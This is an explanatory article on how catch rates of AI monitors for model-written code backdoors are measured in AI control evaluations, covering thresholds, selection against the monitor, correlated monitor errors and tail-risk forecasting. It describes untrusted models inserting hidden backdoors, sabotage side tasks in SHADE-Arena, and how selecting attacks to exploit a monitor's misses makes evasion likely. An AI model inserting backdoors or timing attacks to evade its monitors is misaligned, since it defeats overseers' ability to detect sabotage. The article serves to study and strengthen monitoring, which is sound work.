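# Monitor catch rates when model-written backdoors are selected against the monitor

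## What a monitor's catch rate measures in a backdoor test

In AI safety research, a backdoor test measures how often one language model detects sabotage in code that another language model wrote. The writing model receives an ordinary programming task and an instruction to add a backdoor, meaning deliberately hidden behaviour that the program's ordinary tests do not reveal. A second model, the monitor, reads the finished program and gives it a suspicion score. The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of real backdoors that the monitor flags.

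Developers care about the catch rate because they use their own models to write code for their own systems. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed code backdoors as one of nine ways a model acting against its overseers could contribute to a later catastrophe. The worry was that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 might leave security holes that staff would overlook and later models would easily find. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's risk report for the later Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Backdoors were still one of the routes listed, now eight in total, and METR agreed with Anthropic that backdoors added little expected catastrophic risk.

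Anthropic argued that a monitor would probably need to catch only a fairly small percentage of backdoor attempts, because a few clear detections could lead staff to withdraw the model or watch it far more closely. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one detection in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With three attempts it is about 49%, and three may be more realistic, because Anthropic classed the backdoor route as one that needs few misaligned actions. Independence is also a strong assumption. If the model makes only attempts that the monitor will miss, ten attempts are no more likely to expose it than one.

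### The two models and the score

A model might be asked to write a function that totals a list of invoices. The visible tests run the function on sample invoices and compare its totals with the right answers. Both an honest solution and a backdoored one pass these tests, but under conditions the tests don't cover, the backdoored one also does something the task didn't call for. Researchers know which programs contain backdoors because they commissioned them, so they can calculate a catch rate. A company monitoring real traffic can count the flags but has no full count of what the monitor missed.

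The writer in this set-up is the untrusted model, a capable model whose work needs checking because it might act against its overseers. The monitor is the trusted model, which is usually weaker and which researchers assume will not collude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the lack of verified alignment in overseeing AI systems as a core research gap. In practice, the two can be the same model, as they usually were when Anthropic monitored its internal coding sessions in mid-2025. The company had checked that this arrangement caught synthetic malicious actions about as well as a weaker monitor did, and it thought Opus 4 very unlikely to leave clear misbehaviour unflagged on purpose. It conceded that its direct tests of whether Opus 4 would do so were small and often used cartoonish misbehaviour.

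A backdoor test is one kind of control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would hold if the model being supervised were trying to defeat them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluations" for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or impacts, and calls the field of AI control nascent. A control evaluation adds a red team of people or models that plays the adversary, and it tests the safeguards against whatever the red team produces.

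SHADE-Arena, a collection of simulated working environments that Anthropic used to test Opus 4, follows this design, although it covers more than code. The model under test must complete a benign main task and a harmful side task without arousing the monitor's suspicion. The monitor, an earlier Claude model, reads a record of the model's actions and returns a number from 0 to 100.

### Thresholds and false alarms

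A suspicion score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold. In the SHADE-Arena runs, Anthropic set the threshold at 30 to keep the false positive rate, the share of honest code that the monitor flags, below 1%. A catch rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate at the same threshold. In a made-up example, one monitor scores 100 backdoored programs and 1,000 honest ones, and the researchers flag every program that scores at or above the threshold.

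| Threshold | Backdoored programs flagged (of 100) | Honest programs flagged (of 1,000) | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 90 | 200 | 90% | 20% |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 60 | 35 | 1 | 35% | 0.1% |

Every row describes the same monitor reading the same programs, but its catch rate ranges from 35% to 100% depending on the threshold, which has nothing to do with how well the monitor reads code. Two vendors could therefore quote catch rates of 90% and 60% for the same product. A threshold of 0 flags every program, so it catches every backdoor even if the monitor reads nothing. Flagging 90% of programs at random would match the 90% catch rate in the next row, but it would also flag 90% of the honest code, so the flags would carry no information.

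The share of flagged programs that really have backdoors also depends on how common backdoors are. In the example, one program in eleven has a backdoor, and at a threshold of 30 the monitor flags 70 programs, 60 of them correctly. At a company where about one program in 100,000 has a backdoor, the catch rate and false positive rate would be the same, but for every 100,000 programs, human reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.6 backdoored programs. Raising the threshold to 60 would cut the false alarms to about 100 and the average catch to 0.35.

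This is why developers set strict thresholds. Anthropic set the threshold for its internal coding traffic so that roughly ten of 50,000 actions a week went to a human researcher. A 1% false positive rate on the same volume would have produced about 500. Low false positive rates are also the hardest to measure. If a monitor flags one of 1,000 honest programs, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the result is also consistent with a true rate of nearly 0.6%, so a developer needs far more than 1,000 honest programs to claim 0.1%.

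The honest programs also have to resemble the backdoored ones in everything except the backdoor. If all the honest code is short and human-written and all the backdoored code is long and model-written, a monitor can do well by noticing length. An early figure from Anthropic has a mild form of this problem. Anthropic's monitor caught 50% of a set of synthetic attack records, with a false positive rate of about 0.1% on real internal traffic. A monitor would look better than it was if it reacted to signs that the attack records were artificial, and we can't tell from the two percentages alone whether this happened.

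At the same threshold, the same monitor caught 70% of a second set, made up of simple attacks supplied by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A catch rate therefore depends on the threshold and the particular set of backdoors as well as the monitor. The rest of the difficulty comes from how researchers put that set together.

### Screening the backdoors before the count

A red team may discard or revise some of its draft backdoors before finalizing the test set. The effect on the catch rate depends on whether the monitor's outputs influenced those choices.

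A validity check confirms, without using the monitor's output, that a program passes its visible tests and that the hidden behaviour occurs when its conditions are met. Any serious test needs this check because a program whose backdoor does not work is not a backdoored program, and including it can distort the catch rate. A failed attempt may raise the rate by being unusually easy to spot, or lower it by leaving nothing to find.

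Many published tests use one score for both whether a backdoor works and whether the monitor misses it. In SHADE-Arena, Anthropic counted an evasion only when the model had achieved the side task and the suspicion score was below 30. That is a sensible definition of success for the attacker, but subtracting the evasion rate from 100% does not give a catch rate. If a model makes 100 attempts, 40 of them work, and the monitor misses 20 of those 40, the evasion rate is 20%. The catch rate on working backdoors is 50%, not 80%, because 60 of the 80 attempts that weren't counted as evasions had failed at the task.

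Errors in the set-up can also make published scores wrong. The company told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments on Opus 4.6 had methodological issues, and that the model probably performs worse on the test than reported. METR took this as slight evidence that other experiments in the same risk report had undetected problems.

The honest programs also need a validity check. Ordinary code contains accidental security holes, and a monitor is arguably correct to flag them. But the definition above excludes accidents, so such a flag counts as a false positive unless the researchers removed the faulty program beforehand. They can either keep or remove these programs, as long as they decide before seeing the scores.

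To filter on the verdict, the researchers run the monitor first and then keep or drop each program depending on whether it was flagged. This changes which programs are in the set but leaves their code unchanged. In the table's example, dropping the 60 backdoored programs that scored 30 or more leaves 40. If the monitor gives those 40 the same scores on a second reading, it catches none of them at the same threshold, even though it has not become a worse monitor. If the researchers keep a record of what they dropped, anyone can put the 60 back and recover the original rate.

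Reworking programs alters the test set more than discarding them does. The red team sees the monitor's verdict, changes the program and submits it again, perhaps several times. The final programs were never in the original pool, so putting discarded ones back doesn't undo the changes. Measuring how the monitor does on code that nobody had adjusted to it requires the first drafts, if somebody saved them.

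Training a model on a monitor's scores amounts to reworking its outputs on a large scale. The effect extends beyond any single test set because the model's later outputs change too. Bengio and colleagues cite recent research in which monitoring became unreliable once developers optimised a system using the monitor's scores. Anthropic stated in 2025 that it did not directly train its models against the automated monitors it described. This rules out the most direct form of the problem, though the monitors could still have influenced the models indirectly.

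Selection against a monitor means keeping, dropping or reworking test items according to that monitor's verdicts. Researchers can do this by accident while checking that the items are valid. Suppose they ask a language model whether each backdoor is "subtle enough to count", and that model is a close relative of the monitor. They will then discard programs that the monitor would have flagged and call it quality control. Or suppose a person writes the backdoors by hand while looking at the monitor's scores, and after a week stops writing the kinds that always get flagged. There is no filtering step to report, but the monitor's verdicts have still shaped the test set. To check whether discarding a program was selection against the monitor, researchers can ask whether they would have kept it if the monitor had scored it differently.

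### Hard test sets and patient adversaries

Researchers still have two good reasons to deliberately select backdoors against the monitor, and the same catch rate means different things depending on the reason.

One reason to select backdoors against a monitor is to build a hard test set. If every available monitor catches 97 to 99 backdoors out of 100, their scores barely differ, and most of the testing effort goes into programs that are easy for all of them. Removing the easy backdoors spreads the scores out. The scores can then be used to compare monitors, but their absolute level depends mostly on how much the researchers removed. A catch rate of 25% on such a set does not mean that three in four backdoors would get through in practice. The comparison is also biased against any monitor whose own verdicts were used to filter the set.

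The other reason to select backdoors against the monitor is to simulate an adversary that chooses when to attack. Control evaluations treat selection as part of the threat, and Anthropic counts the choice of whether to attempt an attack among a red team's most important decisions. Here the absolute catch rate does matter, because the aim is to approximate the share of real attempts that the monitor would catch. The selection in the test should therefore be about as good as the untrusted model's own selection would be, but this match isn't automatic. Researchers who filter on the monitor's actual verdicts have information that a deployed model would usually have to guess. If the model would guess poorly, the filtered catch rate is too low as a forecast. If the red team selects less well than the real model would, the catch rate is too high.

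The two purposes also require different tests when a new monitor is introduced. Users of a hard test set want the items to stay fixed, so that the new monitor is tested on exactly the same items as earlier ones. An adversary would choose again with the new monitor in mind. Running the new monitor on backdoors that researchers selected against the old one is therefore adequate for comparing monitors, but it doesn't measure how the new monitor would perform against a model that was choosing when to attack, because the backdoors weren't selected against the new monitor.

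## How selection changes a catch rate

After researchers discard the backdoored programs that a monitor flagged, its catch rate on the rest falls to zero only if it scores them exactly as before. A language model's output usually has some randomness, so the same monitor can flag a program on one reading and miss it on the next. The monitor missed some of the surviving programs because their backdoors are hard to spot and others by chance, and its catch rate on a second reading depends on the proportion of each.

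### Keeping only what the monitor missed

Suppose that the monitor, at a fixed threshold, flags program i with probability pᵢ each time it reads it. The catch rate on the unselected pool is the average of these probabilities, written E[p]. Researchers now run the monitor k times on every program and keep the programs that it missed every time. If the readings of any one program are independent of each other, program i survives with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The probability that it survives and that the monitor then flags it on one more reading is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging both quantities over a large pool and dividing the second by the first gives the expected catch rate on a fresh run:

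E[p(1 − p)ᵏ] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

This is a weighted average of p, with the most weight on the programs that the monitor tends to miss.

In a made-up pool of 2,000 backdoored programs, half are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3), so the unselected catch rate is 60%. On the first reading, the monitor misses about 100 easy programs and 700 hard ones. If the researchers keep those 800 and run the monitor again, it flags about 90 of the easy ones and 210 of the hard ones, or 37.5% of the 800. If they keep only the programs that the monitor missed three times in a row, about 1 easy program and 343 hard ones remain, and the catch rate on the next run is about 30%.

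Further rounds would barely lower the rate, because nearly every remaining program already has p = 0.3. Filtering can't produce a backdoor that is harder to catch than the hardest one in the pool. Reworking changes the code, so the formula doesn't cover reworked backdoors, and their catch rate can fall below 0.3.

In a single round of filtering, the catch rate falls by the variance of p divided by 1 − E[p]. In the example, the variance is 0.09, so the rate falls by 0.09 / 0.4 = 0.225, from 60% to 37.5%. If every program had p = 0.6, the variance would be zero and filtering would not change the catch rate on a fresh run. If the monitor always gave the same verdict on the same program, every p would be 0 or 1, the variance would be 0.24, and the rate would fall from 60% to zero. Two monitors that start at 60% can therefore end up anywhere from 0% to 60% after the same filter. To predict the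 fall, researchers need to know how much p varies between programs, which they can estimate by running the monitor several times on each one.

A looser rule, similar to one researchers have used with planted bugs, keeps every program that the monitor missed at least once in three readings. A program then survives with probability 1 − p³, which is 27.1% for the easy programs and 97.3% for the hard ones, and the catch rate on a fresh run is 43%. With ten readings, the same rule would give 54%, because the monitor misses most easy programs at least once in ten tries. Extra readings make the "missed every time" rule stricter and the "missed at least once" rule more lenient, so a report that mentions only "three readings" omits which rule was used, and readers can't tell how strict the selection was.

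| Rule for keeping a program | Share of pool kept | Easy programs among those kept | Catch rate on a fresh run | Catch rate on the readings used for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Missed on one reading | 40% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Missed on all three readings | 17% | 0.3% | 30% | 0% |
| Missed at least once in three | 62% | 22% | 43% | 36% |

None of these rules changes the honest programs, so the false positive rate stays the same at a fixed threshold and doesn't appear in the table.

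The formula assumes that the readings of any one program are independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides evidence on this assumption from a different task, in which models made rough numerical estimates. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question, repeated answers from the same model had correlations close to zero, between −0.010 and 0.032. Without that subtraction, the answers did correlate, because a model misled by a question once tended to be misled by it again. The formula similarly treats difficulty as fixed for each program and chance as varying between readings. The independence assumption may not hold for every monitor. If a developer runs the monitor with its randomness switched off, a second reading adds almost no information.

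### The same problem in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s. They call the catch rate sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and it varies with how ill those people are. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that clinical studies could misrepresent a test's performance by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later authors named this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because a test can perform differently in different groups without anyone having made a mistake.

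Diabetes illustrates the mechanism because doctors define it by a cut-off on a continuous measure, such as fasting blood glucose. Every measurement has some error, so a patient just above the cut-off may test negative, while a patient far above it will still test positive. Sensitivity will therefore be higher in a study of mostly severe cases than in one of mostly borderline cases.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two studies evaluate the same test for bacterial infection. In the first, which uses 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, the test catches 97% of infections with a false positive rate of 3%. In the second, which uses the general population, it catches 72% with a false positive rate of 8%. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection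 on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. Real tests vary this much too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease for which the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate was 3.8 in patients with high systolic blood pressure and 17.0 in patients with lower pressure.

The 37.5% catch rate in the backdoor example is a spectrum effect. The monitor performs as well on each program as it did before, but selection against it has removed clear cases and raised the share of hard programs from half to seven-eighths. In medicine, the bias often runs the other way and makes a test look better, because clear-cut cases are the easiest to recruit. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* removed the 241 borderline blood samples from a set of 856 to demonstrate this, and evaluated the tests on the 615 clear ones.

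The comparison is limited because a medical test doesn't affect which patients have the disease, and a doctor can usually describe the mix of patients without using the test, by recording symptoms or disease stage. In a filtered backdoor set, the monitor's verdicts determine which programs remain, and there may be no independent description of what makes those programs hard to catch.

### When the same verdicts select and score

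The last column of the table shows the catch rate if researchers skip the fresh run and report the readings they used for selection. Under the one-miss rule, this rate is 0% by construction for any monitor that missed at least one program, so it provides no information about how good the monitor is.

This bias is the winner's curse, which arises when someone picks an item for its extreme noisy score and then reports that same score. It is familiar in genetics, where researchers test a very large number of DNA variants for a link to a disease and estimate effect sizes for those that pass a strict threshold. A variant can pass because its effect is large or because noise pushed the estimate up, so the estimates for the variants that pass are too high on average. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* describes this as a form of selection bias that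 is worst when a study has little power to detect real effects and the threshold is extreme. The comparable situation in a backdoor test is taking a single noisy reading of each program and keeping only the complete misses.

Geneticists can avoid the winner's curse by selecting variants on one sample and estimating their effects on another. The resampling method in *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* does this repeatedly, estimating effects on people left out of the selection step. Statistical corrections also exist, such as those in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, but a monitor's developers can usually rerun the monitor instead. Unlike a patient's genome, a monitor with some randomness can give a new independent result each time.

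Running the monitor again on the selected programs removes the winner's curse but leaves the spectrum effect. Under the one-miss rule, the catch rate falls from 60% to 0%. The harder mix of programs accounts for 22.5 points of that fall, and counting lucky misses as if they would recur accounts for the other 37.5. Both effects also occur under the milder rule, which selects programs that the monitor missed at least once in three readings. Because that rule guarantees each program at least one miss, those three readings show a catch rate of 36%, lower than the 43% a fresh run would show.

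The curse can also arise when the red team doesn't drop any individual programs. Suppose a red team tries ten ways of prompting a model for backdoors and tests the monitor on 50 programs from each. If all ten have a true catch rate of 60%, the lowest of the ten results will be about 49% on average, purely by chance. A red team that reports this result as the catch rate for its most successful approach will understate the true rate by about 11 points on average. Running the monitor on 50 new programs from that approach would give an expected catch rate of 60%. Running it again on the old programs might not, because the red team may have picked a batch that happened to contain many hard programs.

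### What happens to a second monitor

Developers who read about one monitor usually want to know how another would perform, perhaps because they use a different or newer model. Let q be the probability that this second monitor flags a program. On the set filtered by the first monitor's verdicts, the second monitor's expected catch rate is E[q(1 − p)ᵏ] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ]. After one round of filtering, its rate is lower than on the unfiltered set by the covariance of p and q divided by 1 − E[p]. The covariance measures how far programs that are hard for one monitor to catch are also hard for the other.

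In the next table, both monitors have an unselected catch rate of 60%. Each catches a backdoor with probability 0.9 in half the programs (the easy half) and 0.3 in the rest (the hard half). The rows differ only in how much the two monitors' hard halves overlap.

| Share of the first monitor's hard programs that are also hard for the second | Second monitor's catch rate after one miss by the first | After three misses by the first |
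|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 75% | 49% | 45% |
| 50% (unrelated) | 60% | 60% |
| 0% (opposite) | 82.5% | 90% |

If the same programs are hard for both monitors, the second monitor's catch rate falls as far as the first's would on a fresh run, even though the researchers didn't use the second's verdicts to filter. If the programs' difficulty for one monitor is unrelated to their difficulty for the other, the second's catch rate stays at 60% however many rounds of filtering the researchers do. If the programs that are hard for the first monitor are easy for the second, the second's catch rate rises, because the filter keeps those programs.

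Whether the result applies to other monitors depends on this correlation. If it is strong, the filtered set contains backdoors that models of this kind tend to miss, so a low catch rate should concern developers using other monitors too. With no correlation, the filter has selected for one model's weaknesses, and a developer with a different monitor learns nothing about that monitor's weaknesses. The reference model's own score looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing a held-out monitor, one that played no part in choosing the programs, on both the filtered set and the unfiltered pool. Without the unfiltered score, a held-out monitor that catches 45% of the filtered set could be a good monitor that shares the reference model's difficulties or a mediocre one that doesn't.

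The correlation also determines how large the bias is against the monitor that did the filtering. In the unrelated case, if two monitors were equally good, the one that did the filtering would score 37.5% on a fresh run and the other would score 60%.

### How often models miss the same things

Language models make many of the same mistakes, although most measurements of this come from tasks other than finding backdoors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors,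 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

This measure doesn't transfer directly to monitors. It is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. A monitor can miss a backdoor in only one way, so the relevant measure is how often the two monitors miss the same programs. A third dataset in the same paper is closer to that. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since each mistake shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

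Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in models that act as judges, a job much like a monitor's. Across ten judges, the errors of each pair had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers.

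The correlation of 0.21 is low partly because single verdicts contain a lot of chance. In the two-monitor example, verdicts would correlate at only 0.375 even if each program were as hard for one monitor as for the other. If two monitors have the same catch rate before selection, filtering once for backdoors that the first misses multiplies the second's catch rate by one minus the correlation between their verdicts on backdoored programs. A correlation of 0.21 would lower a 60% catch rate to 47%. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.21 figure covers the judges' wrong verdicts of every kind, while a catch rate concerns only missed backdoors.

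The nearest evidence from code is in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which compared five models as code reviewers on 150 samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. If the models' successes had been independent, the expected number of unanimous failures, given 55 unanimous successes, would have been at most about 0.03, whatever the individual success rates. The reviewers were looking for ordinary bugs that nobody was trying to hide, and some samples may have contained more to find than others. Still, the large gap between 19 and 0.03 suggests that the difficulty of code review depends largely on the code.

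Choosing a held-out monitor from another company helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a company raised the agreement between two models' wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, from baselines of 40% and 60%. In the numerical-estimation study, the average errors of two models on the same question correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on the measures least sensitive to extreme values, with no detectably greater similarity between models from the same family. Because different models tend to make the same errors, adding more held-out monitors also has limited value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another and found that together they carried about as much information as two independent votes, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

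A developer should therefore expect selection against one model to lower other models' catch rates too, but nobody can work out in advance by how much. These studies measured correlation across ordinary test items, whereas backdoors that survive several rounds of filtering may be hard to catch for reasons specific to the reference model.

### Filtering collects backdoors that do nothing

So far, every program in the pool has had a working backdoor. Suppose instead that 5 of 100 are inert, meaning that the writing model failed to add a working backdoor and the validity check passed the program anyway. The monitor flags the 95 real backdoors 80% of the time and the inert ones 5% of the time, since they contain little to detect. After one round of filtering, 19 real backdoors and 4.75 inert ones remain on average, so the inert share rises from 5% to 20%.

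In each further round, 95% of inert programs survive but only 20% of real ones do, so each round multiplies the ratio of inert to real programs by 4.75 (95% divided by 20%).

| Rounds of filtering | Real backdoors left | Inert programs left | Inert share | Apparent catch rate on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 19 | 4.75 | 20% | 65% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 54% | 39% |
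| 3 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 85% | 16% |

The monitor catches 80% of the real backdoors in every row. After three rounds of filtering, most of the set consists of programs with nothing wrong with them, but someone who saw only the last column would think the filtering had uncovered extremely subtle backdoors.

A held-out monitor would not expose the mistake, because it would also find nothing in the inert programs. Its catch rate would fall along with the first monitor's, and the researchers could take the fall as evidence that the programs are hard for both monitors. Errors in the answer key could have caused a similar problem in the numerical-estimation study, by making different models look wrong in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible errors. Removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty questions were not the main cause of the correlation.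 But nobody had filtered that set for hard questions. If a similar share of the backdoored programs were inert at the start, two rounds of selection against a good monitor could leave a set of mostly inert programs.

A validity check that is good enough for the original pool may therefore be inadequate for the filtered one. If researchers can check only some programs by hand, they will learn more from checking the survivors, where the failures are concentrated.

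### Many attempts at one miss

A red team can also select among individual attempts. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of 20 attempts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one miss is about 64%. A red team that makes 20 attempts and shows only its best one will therefore usually show a miss, even though the monitor's catch rate is 95%.

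The 64% describes a real risk only if attempts can continue after a catch. If a company stops using a model after the first confirmed backdoor, the model's first attempt would have to succeed, and the chance of that is 5%. Anthropic's argument that a few detections might be enough relied on this kind of response. The 64% is more relevant when catches have no consequences, such as when a red team tries out drafts or when staff dismiss the flags as false alarms.

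Independence also matters here. Suppose that half of all backdoors have a 99% chance of detection on each reading and the other half 91%, which again averages to 95%. Twenty different backdoors, drawn at random, still give a 64% chance of at least one miss. Twenty readings of a single randomly chosen backdoor give only 52%, because that backdoor may be one of the 99% kind, and rereading it doesn't change its detection rate. Submitting the same program again is therefore less effective than the average catch rate would suggest, but choosing which program to submit can be far more effective than the average would suggest.

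### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

When a monitor is very good, a test of ordinary size may contain no misses. Zero misses in 1,000 programs is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 misses in a million attempts. Researchers who study harmful outputs from language models have the same problem, since a model may handle thousands of test questions before release and billions of real ones afterwards. They have used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

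In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace the yes-or-no result of each test question with the probability that the model answers it. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering. These probabilities differ between questions, and most of the danger comes from the few largest. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, convert each to −log(−log p), and plot the result against the logarithm of the share of questions with higher probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the points at the top end should lie near a straight line. The researchers fit this line and extend it to rarer questions than any in the test.

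Suppose that one question in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in questions shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, the worst question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. This forecast can be made even if no harmful answer appears in the test.

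To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate many requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

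They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n questions gets a single response, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the same calculation that gave 64% for twenty attempts, but with a different probability for each attempt. The total risk could be high even when no single question had a high probability of a harmful answer.

Sampling thousands of responses per question takes a lot of compute, so in most of these tests the researchers instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured harmful responses more directly in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five models and sampled 10,000 responses to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when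 it answered each one once with its most likely wording, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 samples.

To do this with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request was a poor guide to other wordings. But after estimating the probabilities for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers could predict fairly well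 how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of what counts as harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which plain sampling is impractical.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the straight-line forecast goes wrong. Random noise tends to make it slightly too high. If the trend bends beyond the range of the test, the forecast can err either way. It can be much too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacked. On real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also built an artificial case in which 0.32% of prompts were of an especially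 effective kind. If we treat the prompts as independent draws, a test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the line through its ten highest scores is fitted only to the less effective prompts.

To fix this, they train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In the artificial case, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the real risk, so they checked their trained models with measurements that the training hadn't used.

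All of these papers study harmful outputs, and none of them tests a monitor. To apply the same approach to a monitor, researchers could replace each question with a backdoored program, and the chance of a harmful answer with the monitor's chance of missing that program. They could run the monitor many times on each of 1,000 programs, fit a line to the ten highest miss probabilities, and forecast the highest miss probability among 100,000 programs. This might work for backdoors that a model writes without regard to the monitor.

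The forecast is much less likely to work for backdoors selected against the monitor, because it requires the test programs and the later ones to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed adversaries who don't adapt, and noted that real ones may adjust their requests to the model. In Schwarzer and Niekum's artificial case, drawing the test set only from the mildest kind of prompt raised the squared error from about 3 to 14. They also proved that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount at the extreme end, if the deployment is large enough. A forecast for selected backdoors would need a test set selected in the same way.

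## Experiments on test sets filtered by a model

When researchers select backdoors against one monitor, a second monitor's catch rate falls by an amount that depends on how much the two monitors' misses overlap. That overlap has to be measured. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled experiment on the same problem with ordinary language questions. They filtered four test sets with 18 different models, one model at a time, and then scored all 18 on every filtered version. Because only the filtering model changed, they could see how the choice of that model affects a test set.

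### How the AFLite filter works

Phang and colleagues used AFLite, a filter that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of commonsense puzzles. AFLite is meant to remove questions whose answers are given away by accidental clues. People who write thousands of test questions tend to leave such clues, and a model can score well by learning them. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that saw only the second sentence got 72% right, while guessing gives about 33%.

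Researchers first train the reference model on a small sample of the questions, then use it to turn every other question into a list of numbers that represents its content. They train many simple classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers. Each classifier learns from a different random part of the data and predicts the answers for the rest. A question's predictability score is the share of these predictions that are correct. The researchers drop the questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a set threshold. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a question that 90 of 100 classifiers answer correctly can be dropped. The researchers repeat the process with new classifiers on the remaining questions until too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

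Repeating the filtering makes it much stricter. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI in a single pass with a single model, keeping the same number of questions. RoBERTa, one of the strongest language models of the time, scored 72.1% on those questions, compared with 62.6% on the questions kept by the full procedure.

The original version of AFLite filters the training and test questions together. Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test set, so they trained their classifiers on the training questions alone and scored the test questions separately. They also removed the limit on how many test questions could be removed in one round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test set.

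### Eighteen models, each used as the filter

The 18 models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which was small even for 2021. Most were encoders, which researchers had to train separately for each task, and the study did not include GPT-3 or other large text generators. Of the four datasets, SNLI and MNLI consisted of sentence pairs, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA consisted of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

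Phang and colleagues filtered with one copy of each model and evaluated another copy that they had trained separately, so the results are free of the winner's curse. The nearest equivalent in a backdoor test would be to select programs with one monitor and test a second monitor built from the same base model.

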